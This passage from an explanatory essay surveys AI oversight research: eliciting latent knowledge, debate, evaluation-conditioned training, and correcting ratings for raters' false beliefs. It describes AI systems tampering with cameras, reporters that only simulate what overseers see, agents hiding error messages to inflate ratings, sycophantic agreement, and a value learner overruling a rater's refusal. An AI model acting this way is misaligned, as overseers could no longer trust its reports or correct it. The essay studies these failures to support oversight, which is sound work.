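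He didn't think any of the practical versions he listed, including debate and amplification, would plausibly meet his standard without an additional mechanism. Debate also has to deal with obfuscation, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so long and tangled that its opponent can't find the flaw. In June 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published work on a new form of debate meant to avoid this. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic still gave scalable oversight and eliciting a model's latent knowledge as examples of alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

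### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. People can't operate the vault well enough to stop sophisticated thieves, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for the actions that this model scores highest.

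Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a robber has taken it. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, it seems something in its calculations must represent the tampering. People would like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is really there.

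To make this possible, developers could add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in English. They would train it on easy cases, such as ones where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases too hard for people to judge.

Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $a$ the actions, and $v(z)$ the video it predicts. Training could produce either of two reporters:

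- The direct translator computes $g(z)$, which converts the predictor's variables into the person's, and answers from that.
- The human simulator computes what a person would infer from $a$ and $v(z)$, and answers from that.

If a robber has tampered with the camera perfectly, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. In the training cases, people can tell what happened from the video and the actions, so both reporters give the same answers and score equally. Mistaken labels would even favour the simulator. If people mislabelled 100 of 10,000 cases, a perfect translator would match 9,900 labels and a perfect simulator all 10,000.

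An overseer who consults a human simulator before approving an action learns nothing, because the simulator's answer depends only on what the overseer can already see. Consulting it can also make the overseer overconfident. Suppose the overseer has watched the predicted video and is 95% sure that the diamond is safe. If the simulator's answer is also that the diamond is safe, and the overseer treats this as separate evidence from a source that is right 95% of the time, the overseer's odds rise from 19:1 to 361:1, or 99.7%, without any new information.

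### Giving people harder cases to label

Training would penalize a reporter that copies people's inferences if the data included correctly labeled cases that fooled an ordinary observer. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to produce such cases.

In the first, a person operates the vault, tries to trick the people watching, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that people could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitated this observer would give the wrong answer. Training might instead produce a reporter that imitates someone who checks all 100 flaws, but that reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands, such as a way to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

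In the second, AI assistants teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that amplification or debate makes these assistants honest and as useful as possible. Even so, training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than explaining it. In their example, a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take far more resources to build than one that only predicts how proteins fold. If people have the resources to learn only part of what the vault's AI knows, a reporter could imitate these better-educated people and still miss attacks based on the rest.

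The last approach, imitative generalisation, replaces the teaching with a search for the change to people's own model of the world that would let them make the best predictions. People then adopt the changed model and use it to label the cases. This could close the gap in predictive knowledge, but the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict every frame of the video and still not know whether to label the diamond as being in the vault.

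The first two methods fail because people lack information. The third gives them the best predictive model available, but they lack a way to connect it to their own concepts. Christiano and colleagues think people might eventually find the connection by studying the new model. If aliens handed us the code of a simulation that contained us, along with the program that renders it as images, the right connection might seem obvious once somebody found it. The researchers wanted a method for recognising the right connection in any model but didn't have one.

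### Penalising the wrong reporter

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, penalising complicated reporters during training might favour the translator. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while a translator only has to find people's concepts in the predictor. But if the predictor is large enough, the translation may be more complicated than the model of a person. For example, if the predictor represents a room as physical fields, the reporter might have to translate those fields into atoms, then molecules, then solid objects before it could count the people there.

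Penalising slow reporters runs into a similar difficulty, because looking up an answer in a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables may not be quicker than simulating a person's reasoning.

Another idea is to compare answers across cases. If two situations are almost identical but the tampering is visible in only one, and the reporter mentions tampering only there, people could suspect that it was reporting what they would notice. But a bad reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator distinguishes situations that look the same on camera. A reporter can defeat this by varying its answers at random.

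These counterexamples show only that each method could fail. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case. They found some of the ideas promising, particularly those that make honest answers require the least computation. In 2021 Christiano gave roughly a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its call for ideas, the Center admitted that it didn't know how to do direct translation.

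### Getting models to say what they know

More recent experiments look for methods that work on actual language models. The October issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a monthly research review, described a study that trained three families of models to keep secrets and then tested ways of extracting them. Its November issue reported that models trained to admit their errors also became more likely to admit hidden objectives, but that detecting lies remained hard. Because researchers choose the secrets they plant, they can check the models' answers, but the secrets are also things that people already have words for.

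Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, instead told the model during training how its evaluator was flawed. When they used the model, they described an evaluator without the flaw, hoping the model would behave as that evaluator would want. For the vault, this would mean training the model with descriptions of evaluators who could see more or less of what happened, then asking it to answer for one who could see everything.

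One of their tasks was to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. A simulated evaluator gave a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ for accepting it. The value of $s$ measured the evaluator's bias toward agreement and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. If these values were evenly spread, accepting a wrong answer also earned an average reward of 1, so a model without information about $s$ would gain nothing on average by checking the sum. A model with that information could get more reward by rejecting wrong answers whenever $s$ was below 1.

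After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator had no bias towards agreement, a description that hadn't appeared in training. The model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions of the evaluator, and its accuracy was 73.8% instead of 51.5%. Six of the nine training runs produced the intended behaviour, but the other three left the model about as likely to agree as before.

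In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on political articles written from four points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each article labelled by slant. When they asked the model for unbiased writing, another AI rated 64.8% of its paired responses as even-handed. The figure was 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels, and 49.4% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The original model, which wasn't trained on the articles, scored 82.0%, so the method recovered only part of the even-handedness lost in training.

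These results suggest that an overseer can get better behaviour than their own ratings reward by describing a better overseer. But the model already knew how to add, and it understood what it means to be suggestible or unbiased. The method therefore helps when the AI has the right concept but the ratings don't encourage the AI to use it. It helps less if the AI lacks the concept, because the AI could then interpret the overseer's word for it only by predicting how people use that word.

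### Translating a concept that is partly wrong

An overseer who could question a direct translator would be well informed in Christiano's sense, at least about whatever the overseer could ask. But building the translator means deciding what in the AI's model counts as a diamond, a person or an illness. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes influenza, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests come down with influenza after a party, Christiano and colleagues want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produced the pattern that people explain by miasma. If somebody poisoned the guests instead, the AI should say there was no miasma, even though the overseers would see the same pattern and infer that there was.

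This translation seems sensible, but it goes beyond anything the overseers have said. Somebody had to decide that "miasma" refers to whatever usually makes people at a party fall ill together, rather than to air with certain properties. Christiano and colleagues say that clarifying the right answer in such cases is a philosophical problem, and they leave those cases out of the task they want to solve.

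Telling the overseer what the AI knows therefore requires a translation wherever the AI's model of the world differs from the overseer's. Approval still saves designers some work, because the translation has to identify which states of the AI's model contain a diamond, but not how much a diamond is worth compared with a guard's life. The overseer can decide that when the question comes up. But approval doesn't spare designers from defining what the overseer's values refer to, as it was meant to, when the AI represents what it knows in its own terms.

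Researchers may be able to warn the overseer without fully translating what the AI knows. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes his main focus as finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and using them to detect misalignment. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to detect structure in a network as training adds it, use that structure to estimate quantities such as the chance of a catastrophic failure, and then train the network to lower the estimate.

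The work is at an early stage. An outside critique, *ARC's research agenda*, counts one concrete result so far, for simple networks with random weights and random inputs. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one critic doubted that anyone knows how to decide which parts of a network's behaviour deserve the most explanation. A reply says the plan has become much more concrete in the past year and no longer seems to need such a method.

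According to the critique, the agenda also includes a mathematically precise function that scores outputs as good or bad. If the method needs such a function, somebody still has to specify values. But another part of the agenda, mechanistic anomaly detection, might require less to be specified. It would flag an output that looks right but comes from the wrong mechanism. The vault's camera normally shows a diamond because light from the diamond reaches it. If the predictor expected the same picture for some other reason, a detector could raise an alarm without any concept of diamonds or theft.

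Refusing to approve the plan would then be a good way for the overseer to avoid robberies. But a new and better way of protecting the diamond might also set off the alarm. To tell it apart from a robbery, the overseer would have to find out what the unfamiliar mechanism did, in terms the overseer understood.

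## Whether ratings can be corrected for the overseer's mistaken beliefs

Developers could allow for overseers' mistakes when interpreting the ratings, instead of telling overseers more. Suppose the email assistant's owner skims an insulting draft and approves it. The approval is evidence that the owner liked the polite email they thought they were reading, not that they like insults.

Lang and Forré worked this idea out mathematically. Their model includes a formula for how far people overrate a robot hand that only seems to grasp a ball, and it also describes how to recover a person's values from ratings based on false beliefs.

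### Matching the rating to the belief

The model starts with a trajectory $\xi$, which is a full record of what an AI did. The person's ontology is a map $\lambda$ from trajectories to the real strengths of the features, and $R_\omega$ is again the reward that the person attaches to feature $\omega$. The true value of the trajectory to the person, called its return, is

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega$$

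The person sees only an observation $o$, such as a log or the results of a few tests. A belief map $\epsilon$ takes each observation to the feature strengths that the person then believes in. The rating therefore follows a second return function:

$$G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

The same rewards appear in both equations. A developer who knows the person's beliefs can solve the second equation for the rewards, then use them in the first.

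One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns a flaw in code that a human rater doesn't detect. In this version, which uses invented numbers, a person rates programs written by an AI. Doing its job adds 4 to a program's value, and leaking passwords subtracts 10. The rater reads short programs closely but only runs the long ones, and believes each long one has a 10% chance of leaking.

| Program | What happened (works, leaks) | What the rater believed | Rating | True value |
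|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and sound | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Short and leaky | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −6 | −6 |
| Long and sound | 1, 0 | 1, 0.1 | 3 | 4 |
| Long and leaky | 1, 1 | 1, 0.1 | 3 | −6 |

Ordinary reward learning matches each rating to what the program actually did. Since long programs get 3 whether or not they leak, the AI can learn that leaks in long programs carry no penalty. If the developer matches the ratings to the rater's beliefs instead, all four ratings fit a reward of 4 for working and −10 for leaking. The long, leaky program then gets its true value of −6, although the rater gave it 3 and may never find out about the leak.

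### Features the rater never separates

The correction can fail even when the developer knows exactly what the rater believed. The overseer who learned the word "diamond" from mined stones had only seen intact crystals that formed in the earth. Suppose the overseer rates every such stone 1, and rates stones with neither feature 0. The developer can infer from these ratings that the rewards for structure and origin add up to 1, but not how to divide it between them. Structure could be worth 1 and origin nothing, or the reverse, or each could be worth 0.5. The laboratory crystal, which has the structure without the origin, would be worth 1, 0 or 0.5 respectively.

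Lang and Forré call this remaining freedom the ambiguity. It consists of every change to the true return $G$ that would leave all the ratings unchanged. Moving an amount $t$ of reward from origin to structure changes no rating of a familiar stone, but it raises the value of the laboratory crystal by $t$. More ratings of familiar stones won't reduce the ambiguity. If the two features also always occurred together in reality, the ambiguity would be zero and the developer could ignore the question.

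They also give a condition for the ambiguity to vanish. If the person could value the features in any way at all, the condition amounts to this: the features of every trajectory must be a weighted sum of feature combinations that the person believes in after some observation. In symbols,

$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_j c_j\,\epsilon(o_j) \quad\text{implies}\quad G(\xi) = \sum_j c_j\,G_O(o_j)$$

so the developer can work out the true value from the ratings alone.

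The password example meets this condition even without the short, leaky program. A working program that leaks has features (1, 1), which equals 10 × (1, 0.1) − 9 × (1, 0), so its value is 10 × 3 − 9 × 4 = −6. We can work out how much the rater dislikes leaks from their slight suspicion of long programs.

However, such large weights magnify mistakes. If each of the two ratings is wrong by 0.1, the result can be wrong by 1.9. A developer who thought the rater's suspicion was 5%, when it was 10%, would put the harm of a leak at 20. Ratings of short, leaky programs make the estimate much more reliable, because the rater is certain that those programs leak.

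No weighted sum of (1, 1) and (0, 0) equals (1, 0), so the developer has to show the overseer a laboratory crystal and explain where it came from. In the model, the resulting rating is evidence of a reward the overseer had all along. But an overseer who had never needed to separate structure from origin might decide only then which one mattered, and might decide differently on another day.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

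The model grew out of earlier work on people who see only part of what an AI does. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) described an AI that installs software while a person judges it by the log. The AI can make its work look better than it is by suppressing error messages, which they call deceptive inflation. It can also prove that an installation succeeded by filling the log with detail the person would rather not read. They call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's. They proved that the AI must be doing at least one of these things if training on such ratings produces the behaviour that rates best, that behaviour isn't actually the best, and the behaviour that is actually best doesn't rate equally well.

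Lang and colleagues then tested a learning method that was given the beliefs of a simulated person. Ordinary learning led to the wrong behaviour in four settings, and this method led to the right behaviour in three of them. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the AI had arranged to hide errors, so the method couldn't learn from the ratings that the person disliked the hiding. One of the three successes had the same kind of ambiguity, and they attributed that success to luck.

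They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the person's beliefs causes at most a proportional mistake in the inferred values. The proportion can still be large, as it is for the rater with a 10% suspicion.

In this earlier model, the person has beliefs about the complete state of the computer. Lang and colleagues recognised that people don't form such beliefs about anything complicated, and suggested modelling only what people expect about the features they care about, which Lang and Forré's model does.

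### Correcting a wrong forecast

A person can know exactly what an AI has done and still be wrong about what will happen next. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study made this mistake. Liang and colleagues distinguish it from the problem Lang and colleagues studied, in which a person sees only part of what the AI did.

Marklund and Van Roy show how to correct for it. They assume that a person scores a clip of behaviour by its bootstrapped return,

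$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $V(s_T)$ is what the person expects to follow from the state in which the clip ends. The rater who wrongly thinks the robot's grid wraps around, for example, puts a high $V$ on the left edge. A system that learns $r$ and $V$ separately can keep the reward and discard the forecast.

Comparing clips that end in the same place makes the separation possible. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, and two clips end at the left edge, one after a single step and the other after three. Their scores are $-1 + V$ and $-3 + V$, where $V$ is the value the rater assigns to the edge. The scores differ by 2 whatever the rater believes about the edge, so dividing the difference by the two extra steps gives the penalty per step.

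Marklund and Van Roy prove that the reward recovered in this way expresses the person's preferences about complete futures, even if the person is wrong about how the future will unfold. The proof requires that the person's beliefs about the future be consistent and that the starting point make no lasting difference to what the person imagines. In simulations, their method recovered the reward efficiently from choices based on false beliefs. An overseer's forecasts affect every rating, but a developer can sometimes remove this effect without first persuading the overseer that the forecasts are wrong.

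### Why ratings don't reveal the rater's mistakes

Lang and Forré's correction requires the developer to know what the rater believed, and the developer can't learn this from the ratings. A rater could have given the long, leaky program a 3 because they thought a leak had a 10% chance and would lose 10 from it, or because they were sure of the leak and would lose only 1. The rating combines a belief and a value, as the choices of Demski's traveller do, and many combinations produce the same number.

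Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a very general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limitations. If $\pi$ is everything the person would do in every situation, an explanation of the person is any pair for which

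$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. The simplest one ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. So even someone who could predict a person's behaviour perfectly could not rule out any reward function. An AI that acted on the wrong one could do at least half as badly as the worst possible choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. Two of the simplest explanations are that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, and that the person wants to do exactly what they do. Neither allows for mistakes. Also, if a sensible pair $(p, R)$ fits, so does $(-p, -R)$, which describes someone who wants the exact opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. This second description is hardly any longer than the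 first.

They conclude that inferring values requires normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. People routinely judge one another's motives and errors, and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. But these judgements vary between cultures, and even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

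The password example relies on the assumption that the rater gives long programs a 10% chance of leaking. Asking the rater is a sensible way to check this, but their answer is also behaviour, so the developer has to assume that the rater knows what they believe and reports it honestly. That seems safe for password leaks but is less safe for beliefs that people rarely put into words, such as what a colleague's short reply indicates about their mood.

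Another way to supply the assumption is to learn it from examples. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a system on behaviour for which the correct reward is already known, so that it learns how people's flawed behaviour relates to their goals. It did nearly as well as possible on an existing test of this ability. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred goals from very poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The approach requires new behaviour to resemble the examples, and someone must know the correct reward for each example. Researchers can ensure they know it for password leaks by planting some, but they can't know it for the laboratory crystal until someone decides what the crystal is worth.

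Beliefs also change while people are rating. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling imperfect people assume their way of acting stays fixed, and tries to infer what someone wants while they are still learning. Suppose the rater reads about a serious password leak, and their suspicion of long programs rises from 10% to 30%. Their rating falls from 3 to 1. A developer who still assumed 10% would conclude that the rater puts the harm of a leak at 30 points, three times the true figure. One experience can be enough to cause a change like this, since Dandekar and colleagues shifted people's preferences with a single video of a car crashing.

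### A model that covers the overseer's

Writing down everything an overseer cares about and believes would be very hard, so Lang and Forré ask whether a developer could use a different model, with its own features $\hat\lambda$ and beliefs $\hat\epsilon$. They say the new model covers the overseer's if, for any rewards $R$ the overseer might have, some rewards $\hat R$ in the new model give each trajectory the same true value, and each observation the same rating, as $R$ does in the overseer's model.

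If the covering model also has no ambiguity, any $\hat R$ the developer chooses that fits the ratings will give the right values. At least one set of rewards that fits must do so, because the model covers the person's. Any other set that fits differs from it only in ways that don't affect the ratings, and without ambiguity such differences don't change the value of any trajectory.

A model covers the person's if a single matrix $\Psi$ translates its features into theirs, both for what happened and for what they believed:

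$$\lambda(\xi) = \Psi\,\hat\lambda(\xi), \qquad \epsilon(o) = \Psi\,\hat\epsilon(o)$$

The matching rewards are then $\hat R = \Psi^{\top} R$, so each new feature is worth whatever it contributes to the person's own features. The developer doesn't have to know $\Psi$ or list the person's features, because $\hat R$ can be inferred directly from the ratings.

If the person might value the features in any way at all, a covering model must still have a translation matrix $\Psi$. For someone who cares about only one feature, the rewards that reproduce their values in the new model form the row of $\Psi$ that translates that feature. Repeating this for each feature gives the whole matrix.

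Lang and Forré suggest getting the new model from a large neural network. The network's internal activity when it processes the full trajectory would supply $\hat\lambda$. Developers would then adapt the network to imitate what the rater would believe after seeing only the observation, and the adapted network's activity would supply $\hat\epsilon$. They would find the weights that best predict the ratings from $\hat\epsilon$ and apply the same weights to $\hat\lambda$.

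Sparse autoencoders give some reason to hope that a matrix would be enough. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in that activity, and people can interpret many of them. If an overseer's concepts are weighted sums of these features, then a suitable matrix exists.

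Some concepts don't have this form. Suppose "diamond" means a stone that is both an intact crystal and mined. A stone with only one of these features has to score 0, so each feature's weight must be 0, but then a stone with both also scores 0 instead of 1. A richer network might have another feature that is active only when both are present, which would solve the problem.

But a richer model also requires more varied ratings. Suppose the network distinguishes password leaks through a log file from password leaks over the internet, while the rater thinks only of leaks in general. If every leak the rater suspected involved a log file, the rater's model still implies that an internet leak lowers the reward by 10. In the network's model, the two kinds of leak have separate rewards, so these ratings provide no evidence about the reward for internet leaks. The developer would also need ratings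 of internet leaks, or would have to assume that similar features have similar values.

### How far anyone has tested it

Lang and Forré left experiments to future work, and in the published version of their paper they call the neural network proposal preliminary. No direct test of it seems to have appeared by late 2026. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that existing ways of modelling evaluators' beliefs require somebody to specify the possible beliefs by hand, and so don't carry over to the free-form tasks that AI agents usually do. The objection fits the software installation tests, where the researchers gave the simulated person exact probabilities. It applies less to Lang and Forré's proposal, which uses a neural network to try to avoid specifying beliefs by hand.

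An experiment on planted flaws in code would be fairly easy to design. People would rate programs without knowing about some of the flaws, then rate them again after learning about those flaws. Researchers would check whether the corrected values matched the second ratings. Testing whether the method also handles concepts would require cases like the laboratory crystal.

### Whose features the values are about

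The correction replaces the overseer's beliefs about a program with the facts about it. It keeps the features themselves, because the rewards are assigned to the overseer's concepts of working and leaking. The corrected ratings therefore still contain the overseer's picture of the world, except for the part that more information could have corrected.

Applying the overseer's concepts to what really happened requires the map $\lambda$, which does the same job as the vault's direct translator. A neural network assigns a number to every trajectory, so it would assign one even to the laboratory crystal, and the number would not show that the overseer had never decided the question.

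Correcting the ratings also changes the AI's goal from getting high ratings to increasing $G$. This makes the AI a value learner, which treats approvals as evidence about what to value. Designers still don't have to write down the 4 and the −10, but the AI may now overrule a refusal, as Demski feared.

Suppose the rater gives a long program −2 because they think it has a 60% chance of leaking. The AI finds no leak, works out that the program is worth 4, and installs it. If the AI is right, the rater gets a useful program they would have refused. But suppose the program sends each user's password to the company that made it. The rater would call that a leak, but it falls outside the AI's translation of "leak". Then the rater was right to refuse the program, and the AI overruled them because it misunderstood what they meant.

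Developers could guard against this by using corrected values only to decide what the AI proposes and letting the overseer refuse any proposal. The overseer would then sometimes reject sound programs, but a mistranslated concept could do harm only if the overseer also failed to object.
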